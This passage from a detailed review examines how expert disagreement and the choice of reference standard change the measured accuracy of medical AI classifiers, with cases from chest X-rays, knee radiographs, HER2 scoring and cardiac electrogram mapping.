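| **Fracture** | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| **Nodule** | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| **Pneumothorax (air around the lung)** | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Majority voting improved on a single reader for every finding, but discussion clearly improved on voting only for oedema and fractures. Readers disagreed about fractures mostly because some had missed them. Once one reader pointed out a fracture, the others almost always accepted it. This suggests that few of the fractures reported by only one reader were false alarms, which explains why labelling an image positive if any reader reported a fracture worked just as well as discussion. This rule also required no further readings, whereas discussion could increase the number of readings per image from three to nine.

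Disagreements over thresholds were harder to settle. Two rounds of discussion resolved 88% of all disagreements within a panel, but the panels didn't necessarily resolve them in the same way. In one case of possible pneumothorax, one panel decided that it was present and the other that it wasn't. The panels still applied different thresholds after discussion, and the second reported 25 to 66 more positives per finding than the first for every finding except fractures. Clear definitions might help. In *International Multicenter Validation of an Expanded AI Diagnostic System for 18 Pathologies* (2026), all the readers reviewed the definition of each finding together before double reading and adjudication.

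Duggan and colleagues recommend choosing the rule for combining readers' labels to suit the finding. They favour counting a fracture as present if any reader reports one, discussion with agreed thresholds for oedema and enlarged hearts, and a majority vote or another kind of scan for ambiguous opacities and nodules. Their data support this approach for getting repeatable labels, but those labels can still be wrong, and discussion might spread one persuasive reader's mistake to the whole panel.

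Adjudication also tends to increase the number of positive labels. In the first panel, discussion raised the number by 8% to 66% for every finding except oedema, where it fell by 6%. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, found a similar tendency in photographs of the retina, which doctors use to grade eye damage from diabetes. Compared with adjudicated grades from retinal specialists, the majority vote of ophthalmologists was too mild for 22 images and too severe for 14. A model that detects faint disease may therefore get more false positives against a vote than against an adjudicated standard.

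When one senior adjudicator settles disagreements, the reference standard can depend heavily on how willing that person is to accept faint signs. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026), two consultant radiologists labelled 650 chest X-rays from Cambridge and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the final labels closely matched a rule that counted an X-ray as positive if either consultant did (kappa about 0.90), but agreed much less with a rule that required both consultants to call it positive (0.21). In most disagreements about atelectasis, then, the senior radiologist evidently sided with the consultant who reported it.

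Seeing the result of the test under evaluation can also bias a panel. Experts received this result in 18% of the studies that Kellerhuis and colleagues reviewed. A panel that knows a model's answer may lean towards it and adopt some of the model's errors, which the score then does not count. Withholding the result may deprive the panel of useful evidence, but Kellerhuis and colleagues recommend it as the more cautious choice.

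### Leaving out disputed cases

Some evaluators keep only the cases on which every expert agrees. If all cases are equally hard and three independent experts are each right 85% of the time, they are unanimous on 62% of cases, and 99.5% of those labels are correct. The evaluator discards the other 38%, but under these assumptions the model's score on the remaining cases is very close to its true accuracy.

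Real cases differ in difficulty, and experts tend to disagree on the hard ones. Suppose 70% of cases are clear and 30% are hard, and a model classifies 98% of the clear cases and 70% of the hard ones correctly, so its true accuracy is 89.6%. Suppose also that the three experts are always right about the clear cases and guess on the hard ones.

| Reference standard | Share of cases kept | Hard cases among those kept | Measured accuracy |
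|---|---|---|---|
| **Majority vote** | 100% | 30% | 83.6% |
| **Unanimous cases only** | 77.5% | 9.7% | 93.4% |

Using the majority vote as the reference standard understates the model's performance, because many of the majority labels on hard cases are wrong. Keeping only unanimous cases removes about three quarters of the hard cases, so it overstates performance. The rest remain because three annotators who are guessing will all give the same answer 25% of the time.

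In the X-ray study by Elangovan and colleagues, Gemini 3 similarly scored 16 points higher for enlarged hearts on the images on which the radiologists were unanimous than on all the images. But its accuracy for support devices was the same on both sets, which suggests that its mistakes on those had little to do with what the radiologists found difficult.

Evaluators sometimes require near-unanimous rather than unanimous agreement. In *Fully automated artificial intelligence solution*, Krishnamurthy, Schnitt and colleagues (2024) tested software that scores breast cancer slides for HER2, a protein that helps doctors choose a treatment. Five specialists scored 120 slides, and their average agreement was 72.4%. The software matched the reference score on 92.1% of the slides where at least four of the five agreed. According to the study's catalogue record, only 92 slides met that condition. The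 other 28 are the ones on which a pathologist would most want help. If all 120 slides had a correct score that could be established, the software's accuracy on the full set could be anywhere from about 71% to 94%, depending on how it scored those 28.

Kellerhuis and colleagues strongly advise against excluding disputed cases because doing so overestimates accuracy. But keeping these cases and forcing a yes-or-no label on each can introduce errors. For example, if a panel thinks that each of 100 patients has a 70% chance of having a disease and labels all of them positive, about 30 of the labels will be wrong. Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2018) used simulations in *Dichotomization of the reference standard* to examine how such forced decisions can bias a test's measured accuracy. Only about 5% of the studies in Kellerhuis and colleagues' review recorded how certain the experts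 were, and some of those used this to exclude patients with uncertain diagnoses.

### The same outputs against different standards

Fytas and colleagues also made a second set of labels for their 650 Cambridge X-rays. The same two consultants read the radiology reports without seeing the images and recorded which findings each report mentioned. The radiologists who wrote the reports had often known the patient's history, which the consultants did not have when they labelled the images.

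Labels based on the X-ray images differed greatly from labels based on the reports. Of 165 X-rays labelled positive for atelectasis from the image, 123 were not positive according to the report. The mismatch was reversed for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, and 93 of 148 positive reports had no positive image label. The consultants agreed almost perfectly about which reports mentioned consolidation (kappa 0.94), but agreement between report labels and image labels was only about 0.22. The consultants' high agreement showed that the reports were easy to read, but it was little evidence of whether the finding was visible in the X-ray.

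Fytas and colleagues then scored many existing models against both sets. The average AUC for consolidation was 0.77 against the image labels and 0.71 against the report labels. For lung opacity, it was 0.77 and about 0.73. Both averages were higher against the image labels even though most of the models were trained on report labels. This may be partly because the evaluation excluded uncertain labels. Across 12 findings, the image set had 248 of these and the report set had 80, so scoring against the image labels probably removed more of the difficult cases.

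The choice of labels also changed which model came first. The model that ranked first for atelectasis against the report labels was ninth against the image labels, and the top model for consolidation on the image labels fell to thirteenth on the report labels. The rankings for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung, which is fairly easy to see) were nearly the same under both standards, with a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. Among vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, the two atelectasis rankings were almost unrelated after developers fine-tuned the models for the task (0.21).

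Some of these changes are less dramatic than they sound, because the fine-tuned models had similar AUCs and a small difference could move one of them several places. When Fytas and colleagues averaged the results over four findings, the same model came first under every standard in Cambridge. A hospital choosing a general-purpose program might therefore have chosen the same one whichever labels it used, but a hospital choosing a program to detect atelectasis would not.

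Different sections of the same radiology report can give different reference standards. Fytas and colleagues labelled 735 cases from MIMIC-CXR, a public data set, once using the "findings" section, which describes what the radiologist saw, and once using the "impression" section, which gives an interpretation. The average kappa between the two sets of labels was only 0.31, and model rankings differed noticeably depending on which set was used.

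Using a more informative scan as the reference standard raises a similar question about what the model should be able to detect. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (2026) used CT to find abnormalities, and its readers then decided which of them were visible on the X-ray. Suppose CT shows 100 nodules, 70 of which are visible on an X-ray, and a model finds 56 of those 70. Its sensitivity is 80% for visible nodules and 56% for all nodules. The first figure measures how well the model reads X-rays, while the second also accounts for nodules that the X-ray doesn't show but that a patient could still have after a negative result.

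A classifier's score can stay the same even when the labels change. Olayinka used data in which five readers had marked cell nuclei in breast cancer slides, first without suggestions from an algorithm and later with them. A separate program, whose outputs never changed, agreed with the readers 54.7% of the time in both conditions. But in 19.6% of 5,188 paired comparisons, a reader who had agreed with the program in one condition disagreed with it in the other. The score held steady because 515 of these changes went in one direction and 503 in the other, so they almost cancelled out. The slides came from only five patients, and the changes might not cancel out for a different program.

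The measured result depends on which experts are chosen as well as on the rule that combines their judgments. Shamshoian, Shanis and colleagues (2026), in *Examination of Pathologist–AI Interactions and Their Impact on Pathologist Accuracy*, tested another program for HER2 scoring against a panel of five expert pathologists and found that its measured accuracy was "highly dependent on reference panel composition". The choice of experts also mattered in the EEG study by Alsherbini and colleagues, where some groups of three reviewers found several times as many positive recordings as others.

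### Fifty knees, scored twice

In the knee X-ray study by Baltay and colleagues, a new standard changed both the labels and which cases counted. The researchers took 50 X-rays from a public repository in which osteoarthritis is graded from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). They left out grade 1, which means that arthritis is doubtful. In the repository, 25 of the knees were graded 0 and the other 25 were graded 2 or above.

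The 51 high-school students, none of whom had medical training, each judged all the X-rays twice, at least 28 days apart. They worked once alone and once with a classifier trained on other images from the same repository. In the assisted session, they answered before seeing the classifier's prediction and could then change their answer. The researchers chose images on which the classifier was right only 70% of the time, with eight misses and seven false alarms, so that the students would get both good and bad advice.

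The classifier's help raised accuracy significantly, from 60.4% to 65.3%, when measured against the repository's labels. A new panel of a radiologist and two trainees regraded the 50 images without having seen those labels. They moved 14 of the 25 negatives and 9 of the 25 positives to grade 1 (indeterminate), and five other negatives to grade 2 or above. On the 27 images the panel considered clear, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8% with the classifier's help, which was not a significant increase.

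Much of the higher accuracy came from the change in images. Of the 27 remaining images, 21 were positive, so a student who called every knee arthritic would have scored 77.8%. The average of sensitivity and specificity, which calling every knee arthritic can't inflate, rose from 76.4% without the classifier to 81.0% with it.

The answers that students changed after seeing the classifier's prediction show where the original gain came from. The table gives the number changed from wrong to right and the number changed from right to wrong.

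| Images and labels | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All 50, repository labels** | 184 | 59 | 125 |
| **The 23 indeterminate images, repository labels** | 116 | 26 | 90 |
| **The other 27, repository labels** | 68 | 33 | 35 |
| **The other 27, panel labels** | 61 | 40 | 21 |

Of the net gain of 125 answers, 90 came from images that the panel couldn't classify. The classifier had moved the students towards the repository's answer on those images, but the panel didn't think the images had a clear answer. Excluding them reduced the net gain to 35, and relabelling five of the others reduced it to 21. Excluding images therefore removed most of the apparent benefit, and relabelling removed less. On the same 27 images, the main analysis found no significant gain with the repository labels either.

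The researchers also kept all 50 images and counted the indeterminate ones first as negative and then as positive. Neither choice gave a significant gain. This is better evidence that the labels matter, because the images stayed the same. The classifier may still have been useful. The net gain of 21 answers was just significant (p = 0.046), and with so few clear images the study could easily miss a modest benefit.

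Using one repository for both training and testing could have inflated the original result through shared errors. If a repository labels faint arthritis as negative, a classifier that learns to do the same is marked right, and a student who correctly disagrees is marked wrong. This happened on two of the five images that the panel changed from negative to positive. Students had accepted the classifier's negative answer 51 times on those images, and all 51 answers changed from right to wrong under the new labels.

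On the other three images, the classifier had contradicted the repository and agreed with the panel. Students had accepted its answer on these images 101 times, and the new labels changed those answers from wrong to right. The classifier matched the repository on 61% of the 28 images whose labels the panel changed in some way, and on 82% of the rest. The researchers conclude that their data don't show a bias shared by the classifier and the repository. Because they had fixed the classifier's mix of errors when they chose the images, the study can't show how often such a classifier would repeat the repository's mistakes in ordinary use.

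There is also little reason to treat the new panel as correct and the repository as wrong. The panel's members agreed poorly before their discussion, with a kappa of 0.18 across the five grades. The panel also gave higher grades on average than the repository, so the two may have had different thresholds. In their discussions, the members sometimes gave different final grades to images that had received the same set of initial grades. Clinicians might also respond to the classifier differently from the teenagers, who had less knowledge to help them resist its advice.

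More extraverted students were significantly less accurate when scored against the repository labels. Rescoring them against the panel's labels reversed the direction of the association, which was no longer significant. The researchers had tested six traits and abilities on only 51 students, and they draw no conclusion about extraversion from either result.

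## What do tests of AI for finding dispersed electrograms show?

Tests by Volta Medical, the maker of AF-Xplorer, show that its software usually reproduces experts' labels of dispersed electrograms. However, the trial paper and regulatory summaries that describe these tests don't report a kappa for agreement between the experts. A research group in Nice had much less success on a small set of recordings that a cardiologist had relabelled after the procedures. Label quality may partly explain the difference, but the two groups also used different models and recordings.

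### Atrial fibrillation and dispersion

In a normal heartbeat, one electrical wave spreads across the atria, the heart's two upper chambers, and makes them contract together. In atrial fibrillation, the atria lose this coordination, but each piece of tissue still activates repeatedly. The usual time between activations is called the cycle length. In *Peak-Based Spatio-Temporal Dispersion Classifier of Multipolar Intracardiac Electrograms in Persistent Atrial Fibrillation*, Frusone, Costa De Almeida and colleagues (2024) use an average cycle length of 162 milliseconds, or about six activations per second.

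A cardiologist finds targets for ablation by moving a mapping catheter around the atria. One common model, the PentaRay, has five branches that carry 20 electrodes in ten pairs. Each pair is called a bipole, and the voltage between its two electrodes is one electrogram. The cardiologist holds the catheter still for a few seconds, reads the ten electrograms and moves to the next site. A typical procedure covers hundreds or even thousands of sites, according to *Identification of Spatiotemporal Dispersion Electrograms in Atrial Fibrillation Ablation Using Machine Learning*, by Ghrissi and colleagues in Nice (2022).

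Cardiologists look for dispersion because it may reveal a wave that sustains the fibrillation by repeatedly circling through a small area of tissue. One lap takes one cycle, so bipoles placed around the circle activate in turn and together cover the whole cycle. A wave passing by would activate them all within a small part of the cycle.

### Definitions of dispersion

Seitz and colleagues described dispersion in 2017, and later papers cite their work but define the pattern differently. Deisenhofer and colleagues require at least three adjacent bipoles whose activations span the entire cycle. *Real-life Clinical Outcomes of Low-voltage Isolation and Spatiotemporal Dispersion Ablation Strategies* uses the same rule and attributes it to Seitz and colleagues. *Ablation for Atrial Fibrillation*, a 2025 review, requires the electrograms to occupy only "the majority" of the cycle.

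The Nice group's definition of dispersion has become looser. Ghrissi and colleagues required three bipoles and a delay of 70% of the cycle. Frusone, Costa de Almeida and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying spatiotemporal dispersion in catheter ablation of persistent atrial fibrillation*, required two bipoles and a delay of more than 70%. In their 2024 paper, they still required two bipoles but lowered the delay to more than 50%.

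The table applies these rules to four invented signals from a patient with a cycle length of 160 milliseconds.

| Rule | Two bipoles, 96 ms | Two bipoles, 120 ms | Three bipoles, 120 ms | Three bipoles, 160 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Three bipoles, whole cycle** | No | No | No | Yes |
| **Three bipoles, 70%** | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Two bipoles, over 70%** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Two bipoles, over 50%** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

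The label can also depend on how the annotator measures cycle length. An activation that spreads over 120 milliseconds covers 75% of a 160-millisecond cycle but only 60% of a 200-millisecond one, so two annotators who apply the same rule but measure the cycle differently may give different labels.

Cardiologists judge dispersion by eye, and the written rule may have little influence on their labels. Frusone and colleagues used the same 430 segments in 2023 and 2024, with the same 112 labelled as dispersed, even though they lowered the stated threshold from 70% to 50%. If any segment fell between the two thresholds, at least one of the stated rules doesn't describe how the specialist labelled the segments.

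Definitions also differ on how dispersed electrograms relate to fractionated ones, which have many small, jagged peaks. The Nice group counts electrograms as dispersed whether or not they are fractionated. Volta's 2020 summary for the FDA, reproduced by the medical-software consultancy Innolitics, calls dispersed electrograms a "non-exclusive subset" of fractionated ones. Volta may have emphasized the link because it was seeking clearance on the grounds that its software was equivalent to an older system that marked fractionated electrograms.

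### How Volta's software marks a site

Volta first sold its software as VX1 and later renamed it AF-Xplorer. According to the supplement to the trial paper by Deisenhofer and colleagues, the software's feature-based model calculates 65 features of each electrogram and uses a set of decision trees to convert them into a probability of dispersion. The software averages this probability with the neural network's, using weights that depend on how closely the two agree, and colours each bipole on a drawing of the catheter. A separate display combines several successive results to show whether the finding is stable.

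Under the trial protocol, cardiologists had to stay at each position for at least two to three seconds and tag any bipoles that the software marked orange or red. They also had to check the electrograms by eye and document any area where they disagreed with the software. The trial paper doesn't report how often they disagreed. That figure would show how well the software matches cardiologists in real procedures, although a cardiologist who has already seen the software's answer may be inclined to accept it.

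Volta's definition of one electrogram is unclear, but the company may be counting single bipoles. All six counts it has published for its training and test sets (275,020, 113,920, 14,490, 14,370, 2,550 and 1,020) are multiples of ten, and VX1 reads ten bipoles from the mapping catheter at once. If Volta is counting bipoles, the training set came from about 27,500 catheter recordings, fewer than the 35,563 that Ghrissi and colleagues used. Each test set would also be effectively smaller than its count, because neighbouring bipoles record much the same activity.

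### Volta's tests against expert labels

Five tests compare the software with expert labels. The first three come from the 2020 summary and the other two from the trial paper.

| Test | Electrograms | Reference standard | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cross-validation** | 275,020 | Labels in the training set | Accuracy over 89% |
| **Three readers** | 14,370 | Three experts' separate labels | Strong agreement, no figures |
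| **Timed comparison** | 1,020 | Consensus of two experts | Software better than 28 physicians, no figures |
| **Single-annotated test set** | 113,920 | One expert's label each | AUC 0.94 |
| **Five readers** | 14,490 | Number of experts who saw dispersion | Median output from 0.02 to 0.83 |

For the cross-validation, Volta divided the training set into five parts and tested a model on each part after training it on the other four. An accuracy of 89% is hard to interpret because the summary doesn't give the share of dispersed electrograms. If 10% were dispersed, a model that always answered "no" would be 90% accurate. It's also unclear from the summary whether Volta kept all of a patient's electrograms in the same part. If Volta didn't, the model could have scored higher by learning the peculiarities of patients it was later tested on.

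The five-reader test is the most informative about disagreement. Five electrophysiologists (cardiologists who specialise in heart rhythm) from France and the United States labelled the electrograms independently, with practically unlimited time. Deisenhofer and colleagues then grouped the electrograms by how many of the five saw dispersion.

| Experts who saw dispersion | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
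| **Median output of the software** | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

The output rises with each additional expert who sees dispersion, so the software evidently responds to something the experts also see. It also classifies signals as dispersed fairly readily. Where only two of the five experts saw dispersion, the median output was 0.60, so a threshold of 0.5 would label more than half of these electrograms positive, against the majority of the experts. The paper doesn't give the probability at which the display changes colour, so the software may behave differently in practice.

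These medians don't show how often the experts agreed, because the paper doesn't report how many electrograms were in each group. Suppose the shares of electrograms in which zero to five experts saw dispersion were 80%, 3%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 10%. Fleiss' kappa would be 0.81. If the shares were instead 40%, 20%, 12%, 10%, 10% and 8%, kappa would be 0.41. The software could have the same six medians in both cases.

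The medians also don't show how much the groups overlap. The supplement has box plots of the software's output for each group and a ROC curve for the single-annotated test set, but the figure doesn't give a kappa or an AUC for each expert. Volta could use its existing data to compare the software with the experts more directly. It could score each expert against the majority of the other four, leaving out ties, and then score the software against the same majority.

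The three-reader test was explicitly meant to measure agreement between experts. According to the 2020 summary, the experts "strongly agreed with one another" and each also agreed with VX1. The summary gives no figures, so readers can't tell what "strongly" means. If three people each labelled a random 5% of electrograms as dispersed, any two of them would agree on about 90.5% by chance, with a kappa of about zero. This test and the five-reader test used similar numbers of electrograms, but neither document connects the two, so we can't use the results of one to fill gaps in the other.

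### Twenty-eight physicians and a clock

In the timed comparison, two experts labelled 1,020 electrograms without a time limit and reached a consensus on each. Then 28 electrophysiologists, who had attended a one-day seminar on dispersion, labelled the same electrograms with 17 seconds for each decision. The software agreed with the two experts more than the physicians did.

The time limit makes the test more realistic in one way, since cardiologists have to read signals quickly during a procedure, but it also makes the result harder to interpret. The physicians may have done worse because they were less skilled, had less time than the two experts, or were tired. At 17 seconds each, 1,020 decisions take almost five hours. If the physicians instead judged ten bipoles together, the task would have taken 29 minutes, but the test would have contained only 102 catheter recordings.

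The choice of reference standard may have favoured the software. Two "annotating experts" set the standard, and it is unclear from the summary whether they had also labelled training data. If they had, the software could have learned their habits, including their mistakes, while the 28 physicians had only a one-day seminar to learn from. Even if other people labelled the training data, Volta may have taught all its annotators to apply the same threshold. Because the software may share many of the two experts' errors, the method of Xu and colleagues can't show here that the software is more accurate than the physicians.

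A difference in thresholds could produce the same result without any difference in skill. Like the EEG experts in the study by Jing and colleagues, the physicians may have differed mostly in how much evidence they required before labelling a signal as positive. Volta could check this by plotting each physician's sensitivity and false-alarm rate on the same graph as the software's ROC curve. If the physicians' points lay close to the curve, the software would be no better than they were at recognising dispersion, and its advantage would come from a threshold closer to that of the two experts. The physicians produced 28,560 labels in the test, enough for this analysis and for a precise kappa, but the summary reports neither.

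Later regulatory summaries don't fill these gaps. Innolitics also reproduces the summary for a May 2025 clearance of AF-Xplorer, for which Volta submitted no new bench tests and relied on its trial in patients. For the next version, AF-Xplorer II, Volta updated the classifiers and added electrograms, procedures and experts to the training set (FDA, 2025). Experts found the new version's maps satisfactory, but the summary, published that September, has no figures for their agreement with the software or with one another.

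The new version also shows a single "high likelihood" level instead of the old version's two, "high" and "very high". According to the summary, this doesn't affect how cardiologists use the software, because they already marked dispersion at both levels. Adding experts could still have changed the software's threshold if the new experts were stricter or more lenient than those who labelled the original training data.

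### What an AUC of 0.94 requires

The AUC of 0.94 on the single-annotated test set sets a demanding condition for the labels if model errors and label errors are independent. Under that assumption, label errors reduce an AUC's margin over 0.5 by a factor of PPV + NPV − 1, where PPV and NPV are the labels' predictive values. Even a perfect model could reach 0.94 only if

0.5 + 0.5 × (PPV + NPV − 1) ≥ 0.94

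so PPV + NPV − 1 has to be at least 0.88. How accurate the annotators would have to be depends on how common dispersion is, which the trial paper doesn't report for this test set. The table assumes that they are equally accurate on dispersed and non-dispersed electrograms.

| Share of electrograms truly dispersed | Annotator accuracy needed for a perfect model to reach 0.94 |
|---|---|
| **50%** | 94% |
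| **20%** | 97% |
| **5%** | 99.3% |

An imperfect model would need even better labels. If the software's true AUC were 0.97, annotators would have to be about 97% accurate even if the two classes were equally common. Cardiologists seem unlikely to judge dispersion this accurately by eye. In the heart-monitoring garment study described earlier, an annotator who reread ordinary rhythm recordings matched only 94% of the original labels, and those recordings were probably easier to judge than dispersion.

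The other possibility is that the errors aren't independent, either because annotators make most of their mistakes on borderline signals or because the software repeats their mistakes.

The five-reader test supports the idea that errors depend on the signal. Suppose 20% of electrograms are truly dispersed, each expert is right 85% of the time, and all errors are independent. Only about 4% of the electrograms with two of five votes for dispersion would then be truly dispersed. The software's median output for this group should be almost as low as for electrograms with no votes, but it was 0.60 for electrograms with two votes and 0.02 for those with none. Even if each expert were right only 70% of the time, about 10% of the electrograms with two votes would be truly dispersed, and the median should still be low.

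The experts therefore seem to disagree mostly about signals to which the software also gives intermediate scores. This is to be expected if many signals are borderline, and it makes an AUC of 0.94 plausible even with a fair number of label errors. But if the experts and the software all mistook the same kind of noise for dispersion, the experts would agree, the software would give it a high score, and none of these tests would reveal the mistake. The trial paper also doesn't state who labelled the training and test sets or whether the two sets came from different patients.

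### The Nice recordings

Ghrissi and colleagues trained several models on 35,563 recordings from 15 patients at Nice University Hospital. Each recording lasted 2.5 seconds and contained ten electrograms. Cardiologists had labelled 1,804 of the recordings, about 5%, as dispersed. The best model, a small neural network, had an AUC of 0.94, the same as Volta's.

Its other results were less impressive. It found 93% of the dispersed recordings, but only 45% of the recordings it marked as dispersed were. At those rates, it would correctly mark about 1,670 of the 1,804 dispersed recordings and wrongly mark about 2,020 others. Its accuracy was 94.0%, while labelling every recording as not dispersed would have given 94.9%. The published specificity of 88% must be wrong or come from a different calculation, because accuracy can't be higher than both sensitivity and specificity. A specificity of about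 94% would fit the other figures.

During live procedures, a cardiologist judged the signal while a software engineer entered the label. Any delay between the judgment and the entry could attach the label to the wrong stretch of signal, especially if the catheter had moved slightly. Frusone and colleagues (2024) also point out that the cardiologist watched a continuous trace, whereas the stored recording lasted only 2.5 seconds. The recording might not include what the cardiologist had seen, so a label that correctly described the tissue could still be wrong for the recording.

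In 2023, Frusone and colleagues reported that communication delays had caused some wrong labels in a set of 13,888 recordings from 53 patients. Only 1,035 were labeled positive. With so few positives, even rare mistakes could make a large share of them wrong. If delays gave positive labels to 3% of the negative recordings, nearly 390 of the 1,035 positive labels would be wrong.

To get better labels for testing, the researchers had the same specialist review 430 recordings after the procedures. The specialist labelled 112 as dispersed and 318 as not dispersed. The researchers trained 11 standard methods and a small neural network on the original labels and tested them on the revised ones. The model with the best AUC (0.62) had an accuracy of 62%, whereas labelling every recording as not dispersed would have given 74%.

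The two studies differed in many ways besides their labels, so bad labels may not explain the high AUC in 2022.

| | 2022 study | 2023 study |
|---|---|---|
| **Patients** | 15 | 53 |
| **Recordings per patient** | About 2,370 | About 260 before the review |
| **Test labels** | Given during the procedure | Revised afterwards |
| **Share of test recordings labelled dispersed** | 5% | 26% |
| **Best model** | Neural network, about 1.2 million parameters | Logistic regression on voltage summaries |
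| **Patients kept apart in training and testing** | Not stated | Yes |
| **Best AUC** | 0.94 | 0.62 |

The best-performing model in the 2023 study was unlikely to recognise dispersion as cardiologists define it, because its input was a few summary values, such as the average and maximum voltage, which contain no information about the order in which the bipoles activated. The study's neural network received the full signals, but it had only 395 parameters and an AUC of 0.58.

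Keeping patients separate between the training and test sets may matter just as much. Ghrissi and colleagues describe five-fold cross-validation but don't mention keeping each patient's recordings together. With more than 2,000 recordings per patient, the training set could have included recordings from nearly the same spot as many of the test recordings, probably with the same label. A model could then do well by recognising the patient or the location, and it would reproduce mistaken labels along with correct ones.

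The choice of recordings could have made the 2023 test harder. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose the 430 recordings, and a far higher share of them were labelled dispersed than in the full set. If the specialist concentrated on doubtful cases, even a good model would have scored lower.

The formula for independent errors also suggests that poor test labels can't explain the low AUC. If the revised labels only just met the condition for Volta's result, with PPV + NPV − 1 equal to 0.88, a measured AUC of 0.62 would correspond to a true AUC of 0.64. For a perfect model to score 0.62, PPV + NPV − 1 would have to be 0.24, implausibly low for labels that a specialist had just checked. Mistakes in the training labels could still have made the models worse. Because the revised labels came from one person, the review could correct delays and slips but not that specialist's threshold.

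Frusone and colleagues also trained models on simulated electrograms, which didn't need a cardiologist's labels. A small neural network had an AUC of 0.93 on other simulated signals, but only 0.39 on the 430 real recordings. A larger version reached 0.51 on the real recordings, and a simpler method reached 0.60. The researchers considered simulated data promising because some models trained on it did about as well as those trained on real data. But none of the models did well on the real recordings, so this is weak support.

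### Rules instead of training

In 2024, Frusone and colleagues tried to avoid the problem of training labels by writing the cardiologists' reasoning as rules. Their program finds the main peak in each cycle of each electrogram and measures the time between the peaks of adjacent bipoles. It reports dispersion if this gap stays above half a cycle for long enough or repeatedly crosses that threshold. It also reports dispersion if the gap grows steadily but stays below half a cycle, so it can label a signal as dispersed even when the signal doesn't meet the paper's own definition.

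Two details may limit the program's accuracy. It uses a cycle length of 162 milliseconds for every patient, although actual cycle lengths vary. Also, whether the gap between two bipoles exceeds half a cycle can depend on which peaks the program pairs, because when each bipole activates once per cycle, a gap of 60% of a cycle in one direction is a gap of 40% in the other.

The program had an AUC of 0.65 on the same 430 recordings, compared with 0.62 for the best trained model. With so few recordings, the margin of error is about 0.06 either way, so the difference isn't convincing evidence that the program is better. The 0.65 is also hard to explain, because a program that gives only yes-or-no answers has one point on its ROC curve, and the published sensitivity of 55% and specificity of 65% would give an area of 0.60.

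The researchers emphasise a larger improvement in F1, from 0.43 to 0.65, but these figures aren't comparable. The first is the F1 for dispersed recordings alone, while the second is an average over both classes, weighted by their size. Calculated for dispersed recordings alone, the new program's F1 is about 0.45, compared with 0.43 for the 2023 logistic regression. Calculated as a weighted average, the regression's F1 is about 0.66, compared with 0.65 for the new program.

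The Nice group has both the original and the revised labels for the same 430 recordings, so it could score one model's outputs against each set. Any difference in AUC would come from the labels, because the model, patients and recordings would be the same. Neither paper reports how the models perform against the original labels or how many labels the specialist changed.

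## Do other cardiac mapping tasks have the same problem?

Other cardiac mapping tasks have the same problem when cardiologists can check a label only by asking another expert. They can test whether a pulmonary vein is electrically isolated by stimulating the heart with small electrical pulses, but no such test shows whether an electrogram counts as fractionated. The problem partly applies to maps of rotating waves and abnormal signals in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers, because physical checks exist but cardiologists can rarely apply them to every label.

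### Fractionated electrograms

Fractionated electrograms have jagged peaks, usually of low voltage. Some cardiologists ablate the sites that produce them because they believe the tissue there helps sustain atrial fibrillation. Commercial mapping systems can mark these signals without a human annotator, but this does not eliminate the disagreement.

*Minimizing discordances in automated classification of fractionated electrograms* (Almeida, Chu and colleagues, 2016) compared the rules built into two cardiac mapping systems, NavX and CARTO. NavX marks each steep downward deflection and averages the time between them. By default, it classifies a signal as fractionated if the average is between 30 and 120 milliseconds. CARTO detects peaks and troughs between 0.05 and 0.15 millivolts and counts the short intervals between them over 2.5 seconds. Seven or more intervals indicate high fractionation.

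These rules can produce different classifications even for a clear signal. Suppose an electrogram has clean peaks of 0.5 millivolts every 110 milliseconds. NavX classifies it as fractionated because its average interval is below 120 milliseconds. CARTO ignores peaks that tall, so it counts no intervals and classifies the electrogram as not fractionated.

Almeida and colleagues used NavX to record 797 electrograms from 18 patients with persistent atrial fibrillation. They used a separate program to apply CARTO's rule to the same signals, so the recording equipment can't explain any difference.

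| | CARTO rule: fractionated | CARTO rule: not fractionated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NavX: fractionated** | 273 | 282 | 555 |
| **NavX: not fractionated** | 12 | 230 | 242 |
| **Total** | 285 | 512 | 797 |

NavX and CARTO disagreed on 294 signals (37%), and kappa was 0.34. In all but 12 of these cases, only NavX classified the signal as fractionated, which suggests that CARTO's criteria were stricter.

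The researchers then looked for thresholds that would make the systems agree more often, using each system in turn as the reference standard for the other. They lowered NavX's upper limit from 120 to 84 milliseconds and CARTO's minimum count from seven to about four, and added limits on three secondary measures. With the new thresholds, NavX classified 45% of test signals as fractionated and CARTO 42%, but kappa rose only to 0.45. At those rates, the systems would still disagree on about 27% of signals, presumably because the two rules measure different things. The improvement might be smaller in new patients, because the researchers divided the signals at random rather than by patient.

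Almeida and colleagues left out expert readers because they considered visual judgment subjective and argued that even a correct reading wouldn't show that the tissue sustains fibrillation. Agreement between two machines wouldn't show this either. By 2016, a clinical trial had found no benefit from adding ablation of fractionated signals to pulmonary vein isolation, and critics had objected to the trial's mapping algorithm. Without an agreed way to label the signals, it was hard to tell whether the treatment had failed or had been applied to the wrong targets.

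### Rotating waves

In *Machine Learning to Classify Intracardiac Electrical Patterns During Atrial Fibrillation* (2020), Alhusseini, Abuzaid and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise rotating waves on maps of the atria. The maps show phase in colour, where phase is how far each piece of tissue is through its activation cycle. The sites around the centre of a rotating wave cover every phase in order, so a reader looks for a complete circle of colours.

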